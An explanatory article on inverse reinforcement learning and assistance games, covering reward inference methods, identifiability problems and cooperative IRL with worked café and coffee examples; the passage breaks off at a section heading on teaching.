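# Inferring a person's true reward function from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and their assumptions

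## What does it mean to infer a reward function from behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to whatever happens. For chess, the rule is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Most of what people want from machines has no such formula. The economists Rawat and Rust give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the reward function is unknown, so the learner watches what a person does and looks for the rewards that would explain it.

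Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). From 2016, a group around him at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI built on it, asking how a machine should act when it can learn the relevant reward only through people. Dylan Hadfield-Menell led the group's 2016 paper that made the person an active partner in the inference, a set-up called an assistance game. In the same group, Lawrence Chan studied people who are still learning what they like, and Nishant Desai studied machines that serve several people at once.

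### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all of this work uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In a simple example, a person spends each morning either at home or in a café. They have two actions, "head for the café" and "head home", and stay put if they are already there. The bus to the café fails one morning in five, so heading there from home works with probability 0.8. Every other move succeeds. A morning in the café has a reward of 1, a morning at home has a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

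A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. The discounted return of a run of mornings is the first reward, plus 0.9 times the second, plus 0.81 times the third, and so on. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from there. For the policy "always head for the café", the value of being in the café is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The value V of being at home has to satisfy V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), which gives 8.78. The best achievable values obey the same kind of equation with a choice built in, the Bellman equation:

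V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The equation has exactly one solution when there are finitely many states and γ is below 1. The quantity in square brackets is called Q(s, a), and it is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At home, heading for the café has a Q of 8.78 and staying in has a Q of 7.90, so wasting one morning at home loses 0.88 in value.

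A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, and in some versions the next state. Suppose the café gives out a free pastry on every tenth visit, and the pastry is all the person cares about. The ninth and tenth visits should then have different rewards, but a model whose only states are "home" and "café" treats them as the same state, so no function of those states can tell them apart. The modeller can fix this by adding the number of stamps on the person's loyalty card to the state. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends partly on what the state records, and researchers disagree about how well such additions can capture the things people really want.

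### The inverse problem

Russell asked for the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) states this problem as an MDP in which everything is known except the reward. In the café example, the observer knows how the bus runs, including its failures, sees the person set out each morning, and has to find two numbers, R(home) and R(café).

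*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell wanted to use the inferred reward in models of human and animal learning, since reinforcement learning might serve as such a model and needs a reward. They also wanted to build agents that could do a job well after watching an expert. Many people do this by copying the expert's policy, but Ng and Russell preferred to infer the reward because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018).

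An inferred reward can remain useful when circumstances change and copied behaviour no longer works. If the café moves across the river, a copied habit of boarding the number 8 bus is useless, but knowing that the person wants to be in the café still lets us form a plan. Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), add that even a different noise level in the transitions is probably enough to spoil a learned policy, while the reward stays the same. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to imitate demonstrations failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. An ant with access to an inferred reward developed a new, crawling gait.

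All of this assumes that the learner has found the right reward function. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out Russell had noticed in 1998. Every method below is partly a way of choosing among these reward functions.

### Margins and matched features

Ng and Russell began with the ideal case, in which the learner knows the person's whole policy and the policy is optimal. Label the actions so that the person's own choice is number 1 in every state. Let R list the reward of each state and let P₁ and P_a hold the transition probabilities under the person's action and under some alternative a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative,

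(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every entry. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is just the list of values of the observed policy. The inequality therefore compares where the person's action leads, on average, with where a single deviation would lead, and requires that no deviation be an improvement.

In the café example, the condition reduces to R(café) ≥ R(home). Rewards of 1 for the café and 0 for home satisfy this condition, as do 100 and 0, 0 and −5, and even 0 and 0, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. To choose among the possible reward functions, Ng and Russell added tie-breakers. They favoured rewards that make the person's action beat the next best by as wide a margin as possible, with a cap on the size of the rewards and a penalty that pushes most states' rewards towards zero. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, then finds the reward function. A variant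 for the more realistic case, in which the learner sees only sample runs, compares the person's policy with a growing list of others.

These tie-breakers are sensible, but the researchers chose them, and they carry no information about the person. In the café example, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and no penalty, the widest margin comes from giving the café 1 and home −1, even though the person has nothing against being at home.

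Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a learner can match an expert's performance without identifying the expert's true reward. They described each state by a few features φ (for a car, say, its speed and its distance from the car ahead) and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ(s). The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ lists the policy's average discounted total for each feature. If the learner's totals equal the expert's, their policies have the same value, whatever the weights.

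Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for weights under which the expert outperforms every policy tried so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the margin is close to zero. They acknowledge that this may never recover the expert's reward function. Their guarantee covers only performance in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. It doesn't extend to using the learned reward in other environments, which is why Ng and Russell wanted to infer a reward.

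People also make mistakes, which strict optimality does not allow for. Suppose the person in the example stays at home one morning in ten for no particular reason. Both actions can be optimal in the same state only if they are equally good, so we would have to infer that R(café) = R(home), and that the person is indifferent between the two despite choosing the café nine mornings in ten. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) criticises margin methods more generally because they have difficulty whenever no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which happens often with real data.

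### Bayesian inference with a fallible person

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single answer with a probability for every candidate reward function. This needs a behavioural model, an assumed link between the reward and what the person does. Theirs gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q(b; s, R)), summed over all available actions b

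This is called Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution of the same form in physics. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. When β is 0, they choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick the best action. With β at 2, the person in the café example sets out on about 85 per cent of the mornings that begin at home.

Bayes' rule does the rest. The learner starts from a prior probability P(R) for each reward function and multiplies in the probability of each observed choice:

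P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

This multiplication is valid because Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the person follows a stationary policy, one that does not change with time or with what the person has seen so far. They also assumed that the person is trying to collect reward and isn't experimenting.

A single choice between two drinks is enough to see it work. A person prefers either coffee or tea, and the preferred drink is worth 1 and the other 0. The learner considers the two possibilities equally likely and takes β to be 2. A coffee lover then picks coffee with probability e² / (e² + 1), which is 0.88, and a tea lover picks it with probability 0.12. After one coffee the probability that the person prefers coffee is

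(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second coffee raises the probability to 0.98. Each coffee multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and each tea divides them by the same amount, so one of each returns the learner to even odds.

The inference depends heavily on β. If the learner had assumed a β of 0.5, the same first coffee would have moved the probability only to 0.62; with a β of 5, it would have moved it above 0.99. Because β only multiplies the reward, someone who cares twice as much but chooses half as reliably behaves the same way.

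Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine with a probability distribution over reward functions minimises its expected loss by following the best policy for the average reward function. For any fixed policy, the value is a linear function of the rewards, so averaging the rewards first gives the same result as averaging the values afterwards. After one coffee, the average reward is 0.88 for coffee and 0.12 for tea, so the machine should bring coffee. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case. It returns the most probable reward function when the policy is optimal and fully known and the prior favours rewards close to zero.

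Their tests used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated agents, one that had not quite finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's were. Neither agent followed the Boltzmann formula, so this is some evidence that the method tolerates a slightly wrong behavioural model. But both agents were close to optimal, so the tests don't show how well the method works for people who err badly or in a consistent direction. The method was also limited by the computation it required, and Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had so far demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments.

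### Maximum entropy

Many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same feature totals, so Abbeel and Ng's feature matching doesn't determine which one to assume. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the greatest entropy, which assumes nothing beyond the match itself. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a whole path is then proportional to exp(w · f), where w is the vector of reward weights and f is the path's feature totals. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability increases exponentially with its reward.

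The maximum entropy model resembles the Boltzmann formula, but it applies to whole paths, while Ramachandran and Amir's version applies to single actions, so the two can give different predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B. One is separate all the way, and the other two share their first stretch and then fork. If drivers choose at random at each junction, half take the separate route and a quarter take each of the others. Under maximum entropy, a third take each route. A learner that assumed the wrong model would attribute differences in traffic to the drivers' preferences when they came from the layout of the roads.

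The learner fits the weights through repeated small corrections. Each time, it computes the feature totals its current weights predict, subtracts them from the observed totals, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference. If drivers cover more motorway miles than predicted, motorway miles get a higher weight. The corrections stop when the totals match, and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee then applies.

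Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their road network had over 300,000 states, and they described each path with 22 features, including road type, speed and turns. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 trips they had held back, given where each began and ended.

| Model | Route distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
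|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement in prediction over the junction-by-junction model is real but small. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward function, so the experiment could not test whether the learned weights match it. That may not matter much for recommending routes, and this application has grown. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system fitted to 110 million trips. It improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent and is the largest published use of IRL they know of.

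Roads are predictable, but when outcomes involve chance, maximising the entropy of whole paths favours actions with uncertain results. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices, which they called causal entropy. In their model, the person behaves as if maximising reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. This again gives the Boltzmann formula, with β equal to 1 and a "soft" version of Q that replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with log Σ exp Q(s, a). Ramachandran and Amir's model computes Q as though the person will make every later choice perfectly, even if they make a mistake now, whereas the soft version allows for variation in later choices too.

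Economists had already reached the same formula in a different way. Since the 1980s they have used dynamic discrete choice models to estimate preferences from sequences of choices, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under standard conditions the two approaches give identical probabilities for everything an observer can see. But the economists don't treat the randomness as mistakes. In their models, each option has a small extra attraction that varies from one occasion to the next and that the observer can't see, and the person always takes the best option on the day. So when the coffee lover orders tea, as happens 12 per cent of the time, it may be a mistake, or the person may have fancied tea. The difference doesn't matter for forecasting tea sales, but it does for a machine that is supposed to give people what they want, because it should bring coffee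 if the order was a mistake and tea if it wasn't.

### What the methods take for granted

Five assumptions run through this work, and the evidence for and against each is different.

1. The person has a reward function, and it stays fixed. Bayes' rule pools Monday's choice with Friday's as evidence about the same R.
2. The reward is Markovian, given the states that the modeller has chosen.
3. The person knows the reward and acts nearly optimally on it. Boltzmann rationality permits errors, but costly errors have to be rare.
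4. The learner knows the behavioural model, including the value of β.
5. There is one person, or at any rate one reward function to find.

Not every paper makes all five assumptions. Ng and Russell required perfect optimality, but Ramachandran and Amir did not. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, dropped the stationary policy and modelled the person as still learning. The fourth assumption also covers what the person thinks they are doing. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 paper on learning rewards from human feedback, objects that standard IRL treats people as simply pursuing their reward, even when doing so communicates it poorly. For example, someone who wants coffee every morning at eight would rather say so than make it for several days while a machine watches. Assistance games relax this assumption by letting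 the person teach. The fifth assumption appears in the work of Ziebart and colleagues, who fitted one set of weights to all 25 taxi drivers and called the result the drivers' collective utility function.

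## Can behaviour single out one reward function?

Suppose a learning algorithm is given the right behavioural model, a correct description of how the environment works, and enough observations to determine how often the person takes each action in each state. The person's reward function is identifiable if this information determines it, and partially identifiable if the information only narrows down the candidates. When the reward function isn't identifiable, a better algorithm can't help, because the data don't contain the information needed to choose between the remaining candidates.

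A perfectly rational person's behaviour cannot single out one reward function, because a reward of zero everywhere fits whatever they do. Excluding constant rewards barely helps. If the person has one best action in each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others also fits, whatever the person actually wants.

A Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour reveals more about their reward function. If the reward were zero everywhere, they would choose every action equally often, so someone who sets out for the café nine mornings in ten must care about something. The frequencies also show how much more the person values one action than another. But many reward functions produce exactly the same frequencies.

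### Potential shaping

Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On each move the person now pays the potential of the state they leave and collects the discounted potential of the state they reach. Ng and colleagues introduced this change, potential shaping, in 1999. Along a run of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms come to

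[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, and discounting shrinks the last one to zero. Only the starting state's potential remains, and no action can change it. Every Q(s, a) in a given state therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s). The gaps between actions don't change, so neither do a perfectly rational person's choices. Kang proves the same for the soft version of the Boltzmann formula, where lowering every Q in a state by the same amount multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

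In the café example, the true rewards are 1 in the café and 0 at home. If the café has a potential of 10 and home has a potential of 0, a morning of staying in the café is worth 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and leaving it is worth 1 + 0 − 10 = −9. A successful trip there from home is worth 9, and staying at home is still worth 0. These rewards describe someone who gets nothing from sitting in cafés but loves arriving at them and hates leaving. That person behaves exactly like the original one and makes mistakes at the same rate. At home, setting out is still better than staying in by 0.88, and in the café, staying is still better than leaving by 1.10.

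Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole family for a demonstrator who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Pick any value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the weight on the bonus, equal to 1/β. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, or two out of four in the café example.

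If we set every v(s) to zero and λ to 1, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Someone who sets out nine mornings in ten gets a reward of −0.11 for setting out and −2.30 for staying in. This member of the family fits the behaviour perfectly, but we learn nothing from it about what the person wants, because it only restates how often they take each action.

Economists met the same problem in dynamic discrete choice. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that choices under one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor determine the reward only up to a potential. Economists usually resolve this by choosing an anchor action in each state and treating its reward as known. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which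 preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous", since a model with the wrong anchor still fits the observed choices but can mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

The café example supports Rawat and Rust's point. Suppose the modeller gives "head home" a reward of 0 in both states, although the person enjoys the morning in the café before heading home. To fit the behaviour, the model then has to assign a reward of 0.72 to setting out from home. If the bus company closes the route, the true reward makes the person indifferent between setting out and staying in, but the model predicts that they will still prefer to walk to the stop. An anchor is safer when it comes from everyday life. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, in which readers can always stop reading, and a payoff of zero for stopping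 is easy to defend.

### Recovering enough to act well

A machine may not need the true reward. If every candidate that fits the data leads to the same actions, the machine can use any of them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They worked out which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data unchanged, and which would leave the result of each use of the reward unchanged, such as computing an optimal policy. The data are good enough for a use if every change to the reward that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result unchanged.

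Besides choices, they looked at comparisons, in which a person judges which of two stretches of behaviour is better and makes Boltzmann-style errors.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational person's choices in every state | Potential shaping; shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average |
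| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for transitions that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions |

Short stretches reveal so much because the changes that potential shaping makes to rewards cancel out only when later rewards are counted too. A person who compares one morning in the café with nothing at all is judging a single reward, so shaping would change the answer. Noise also helps. If a person errs more often as the gap between two stretches narrows, their error rate reveals the size of the gap as well as which stretch is better. But as Skalse and colleagues point out, this works only if the errors follow the assumed formula.

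Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine will act in the same environment where the person gave the data. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they only reveal how the person ranks outcomes, and a ranking isn't enough to decide whether a good chance of the best outcome is worth the risk of the worst.

The ambiguity can do damage when the environment changes. In the shaped version of the café example, the person gets 9 for reaching the café from home and 0 when the bus fails. As the bus works four times in five, setting out is worth 7.2 on average. A reward of 7.2 for setting out, whether or not the bus comes, would produce the same behaviour, so the learner could infer that reward instead. Suppose the service then deteriorates until the bus fails nine mornings in ten. Under the true reward, anyone already in the café should stay there, but under the learned one they should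 leave at once, take the loss of 9, and collect 7.2 every morning for waiting at the stop. Starting from the café, a machine that followed this plan would get the person a true value of about 1.7, when staying put is worth 10.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general result that is just as bad. Where the transition probabilities have changed, we can choose any average values for the new environment, and some reward function will have those values and still fit the old data perfectly. Their proof uses rewards that depend on the next state, but ruling these out doesn't remove the danger, since both the true reward and the harmful one in the café example depend only on the state and action. However, Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that all the rewards that fit can give the same predictions for some changes in circumstances.

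### What other environments reveal

If changing the environment exposes the difference between two rewards, the learner can also use such changes as evidence. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) showed, in Cao and colleagues' summary, that watching the demonstrator in several well-chosen environments identifies a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant. The scale remains unknown because this demonstrator is perfectly rational and would act the same way if every reward doubled.

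Cao and colleagues showed that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-like and λ is known. In a single policy, the learner can't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the states it leads to. Changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor changes the contribution of future value but not the immediate reward, which gives the learner a second set of equations with the same rewards in them. If the two environments differ enough, the reward is determined up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour in this model. In the café example, the second environment could have a bus with a different failure rate, or the same tastes could be combined with a different discount factor.

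Two environments that hardly differ would satisfy the theorem's conditions, but small errors in the estimated policies would then cause large errors in the inferred reward. The theorem also assumes that the reward is the same in both environments, so it wouldn't apply to a person whose tastes changed along with the bus service.

The learner may also not need to identify the reward fully. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) extends this work to several experts. According to Rawat and Rust, it proves that a learned reward will transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the data don't fully determine the reward.

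Modellers can also restrict the reward instead of collecting more data. If the reward in the café example may depend only on where the person is, a Boltzmann-rational person's choices in one environment determine the difference in reward between the café and home. Fu and colleagues' method, which let the simulated ant crawl on two legs, relies on such a restriction. It learns a reward and a potential separately. According to Kang, this separation is guaranteed to recover the true reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected and training reaches its exact optimum.

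Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose environments when they are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics lab, for example, can easily alter an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their learner first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one where the best policy is most sensitive to what is still uncertain. After n rounds, the value lost by acting on the estimate is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many environments are available. In environments outside the original set, some error may remain no matter how many rounds are run.

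In experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations its competitors did to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that β is known. If the expert falls short of the assumed model, this adds an error proportional to the shortfall.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from the feasible reward set, meaning every reward function compatible with the behaviour. They assume only an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses by not acting optimally, and keep the reward functions that satisfy all the limits. They don't use the Boltzmann formula.

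Suppose two people have the same tastes, and habit can lead each to choose a drink with a reward up to 0.1 below the best. One drinks only coffee, so coffee must be within 0.1 of the best drink, but tea could still be worthless. The other drinks only tea, so tea must also be within 0.1 of the best. Observing both people therefore rules out any reward function in which coffee and tea differ by more than 0.1.

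Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues proved that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator tries enough actions that nobody had tried before and has a low enough limit. If the demonstrators vary enough, the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if none of them is nearly optimal. But a reward that is the same everywhere is always in the set, so the learner needs another rule for choosing among the candidates. Someone also has to supply the limits, and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

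### When the behavioural model is unknown

The settings discussed so far give the learner some knowledge of how people turn what they want into what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) removes that knowledge. In the paper, a planner maps a reward function to a policy and includes all of a person's skill, errors and biases. The learner knows the policy perfectly and must infer both the planner and the reward function.

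At least three explanations perfectly fit the behaviour of a person who always heads for the café. The person may like being there and plan well. They may hate it and have a planner that always picks the worst available action. Or they may want nothing at all and have a planner that sends them to the café whatever the reward.

The second explanation works for any planner p and reward R. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the two planner-reward pairs produce the same behaviour in all of them. Every reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is allowed to ignore the reward. A Bayesian learner therefore needs a prior over planners before it can compute how likely the behaviour is under a given reward.

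Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that a machine with no information about the reward has no safe policy. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference could identify a person's true reward function. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A program that produces a planner and a reward needs only a few more lines to produce the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. But a few lines are also enough to turn the policy into a useless explanation. One such explanation combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for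 anything else with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Another combines a reward of zero with a planner that just outputs the policy. Both are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer, though this part is a conjecture. A realistic planner would have to record the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices count as irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing the opposite case. Specifying one sensible planner would require settling all these questions, and the policy alone doesn't settle them.

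The conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the useless ones, and so would its sign-flipped version, which adds only two minus signs. Small differences in length can still matter, because in a prior that halves with every extra bit, a ten-bit difference makes one explanation roughly a thousand times as likely as another. But the size and even the direction of such a small gap can depend on the programming language, which has nothing to do with the person. Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold only for languages that can express these simple operations briefly.

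People still infer each other's wants constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour, and they hope that a few will be enough. Even the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance rules out the planner that always picks the worst action.

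Another approach starts with cases where the reward is hardly in doubt. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that assumes professional tennis players serve to win the game, and uses the direction of their serves to infer how likely they think each direction is to succeed. A learner could study a person's planner in such cases and then apply what it learns where the reward is unknown.

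Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could learn a demonstrator's biases from data without being given a list of possible biases. They represented the planning algorithm as a differentiable planner, a program that computes a policy from a reward and can be adjusted by gradient descent. The learner still needed normative assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite an early draft, mention two. One was that the demonstrator is close to Boltzmann-rational, so the planner started from Boltzmann rationality and then adapted to the behaviour. The other came from training the planner on examples with known rewards.

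Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner only approximates exact planning, and the accuracy lost by switching to one was much greater than the gain from learning the biases. So modest assumptions can make the problem tractable, as Armstrong and Mindermann hoped, but in these experiments the learner would have done better with an exact planner and a somewhat wrong model of the person. The loss came from the planning software of the time, and better software could reduce it. For the foreseeable future, Shah and colleagues recommended combining learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had taken a similar approach in 2015, when they inferred people's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning.

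## What changes when the person and the machine cooperate?

In most of the methods so far, the person acts as if nobody is watching and the machine only watches. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two faults in building a helpful robot this way.

One fault is that the robot may adopt the person's reward as its own. Someone who makes coffee every morning evidently wants coffee, but a robot that learns this shouldn't try to get coffee for itself. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI risk, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that learns from someone's morning routine and then washes its own face, when the person would rather it made the coffee while they washed their own face. The designer can easily fix this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, which it infers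 from what it observes.

The other fault, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, and efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone making a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has stood on the hotplate too long. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it these things, and the robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does, but standard IRL doesn't allow for deliberate teaching or for questions from the robot.

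In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the person and the robot two players in one game with a shared reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on solving large assistance games, also credits the idea to Fern and colleagues, who published a similar model in 2014 but treated the person as part of the robot's environment. In the 2016 game, the person chooses actions knowing that the robot will learn from them, and so can have a reason to teach.

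### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. The person has one turn and can make two items. The robot then has one turn and can make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. It doesn't know which kind the person prefers. Eight elements define the game:

| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Stock of each item, and the round |
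| Aᴴ | The person's actions | 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | New items join the stock |
| Θ | Possible values of the reward parameter θ | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | Reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | θ per paperclip made, 1 − θ per staple made |
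| P₀ | Probability of each starting state and θ | No stock; every θ equally likely |
| γ | Discount factor | 1, so later rewards count in full |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀, a distribution both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The robot's policy can use only the states and actions it has seen, so the robot can't work out θ from the rewards.

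The reward is Markovian, although the players' policies may use the whole history. The parameter θ never changes during the game, and the person knows it from the first step. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a static θ is wrong if θ stands for how someone feels from day to day. It is more plausible if θ stands for what the person would want overall, but then it is doubtful that they know it at the start. Later work by the same group studies people who don't know θ at the start.

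### Planning for both players at once

The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected return, averaged over the possible values of θ. This is usually extremely hard when cooperating players see different things, because each must allow for everything the other might have seen. The known algorithms for the general problem take doubly exponential time. In this game, however, θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't.

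Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees the states and both players' actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.4, and one of each otherwise". The person takes the action the rule assigns to their own θ. The coordinator sees that action and updates the probability of each value of θ.

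The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent can't see part of the state and acts on a probability distribution over it. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. In the general problem, the hidden state would also have to include each player's past observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every pair of policies has a coordinator policy with the same return. The players can also carry out any coordinator policy themselves, so the best coordinator policy gives them the best pair of policies.

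An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current probabilities of the hidden states. Both players can see the state of the world, so these probabilities are just the robot's belief about θ. The robot can therefore discard its record of the person's actions and keep only the resulting belief. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

If the person has three actions and θ has 10 possible values, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the person has full information.

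The robot's task becomes simpler once the person stops teaching, because its belief can no longer change. Ramachandran and Amir's result then applies, and the robot should act as though the average reward were the true one. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples then considers every θ from 0 to 1/3 equally likely, with an average of 1/6. Making 90 staples is worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, and making 50 of each is worth 50, so the robot should make staples. If the person could still tell it more, acting on the average immediately might be worse than waiting or asking. The same group examines this choice in the off-switch game.

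### Giving up reward to teach

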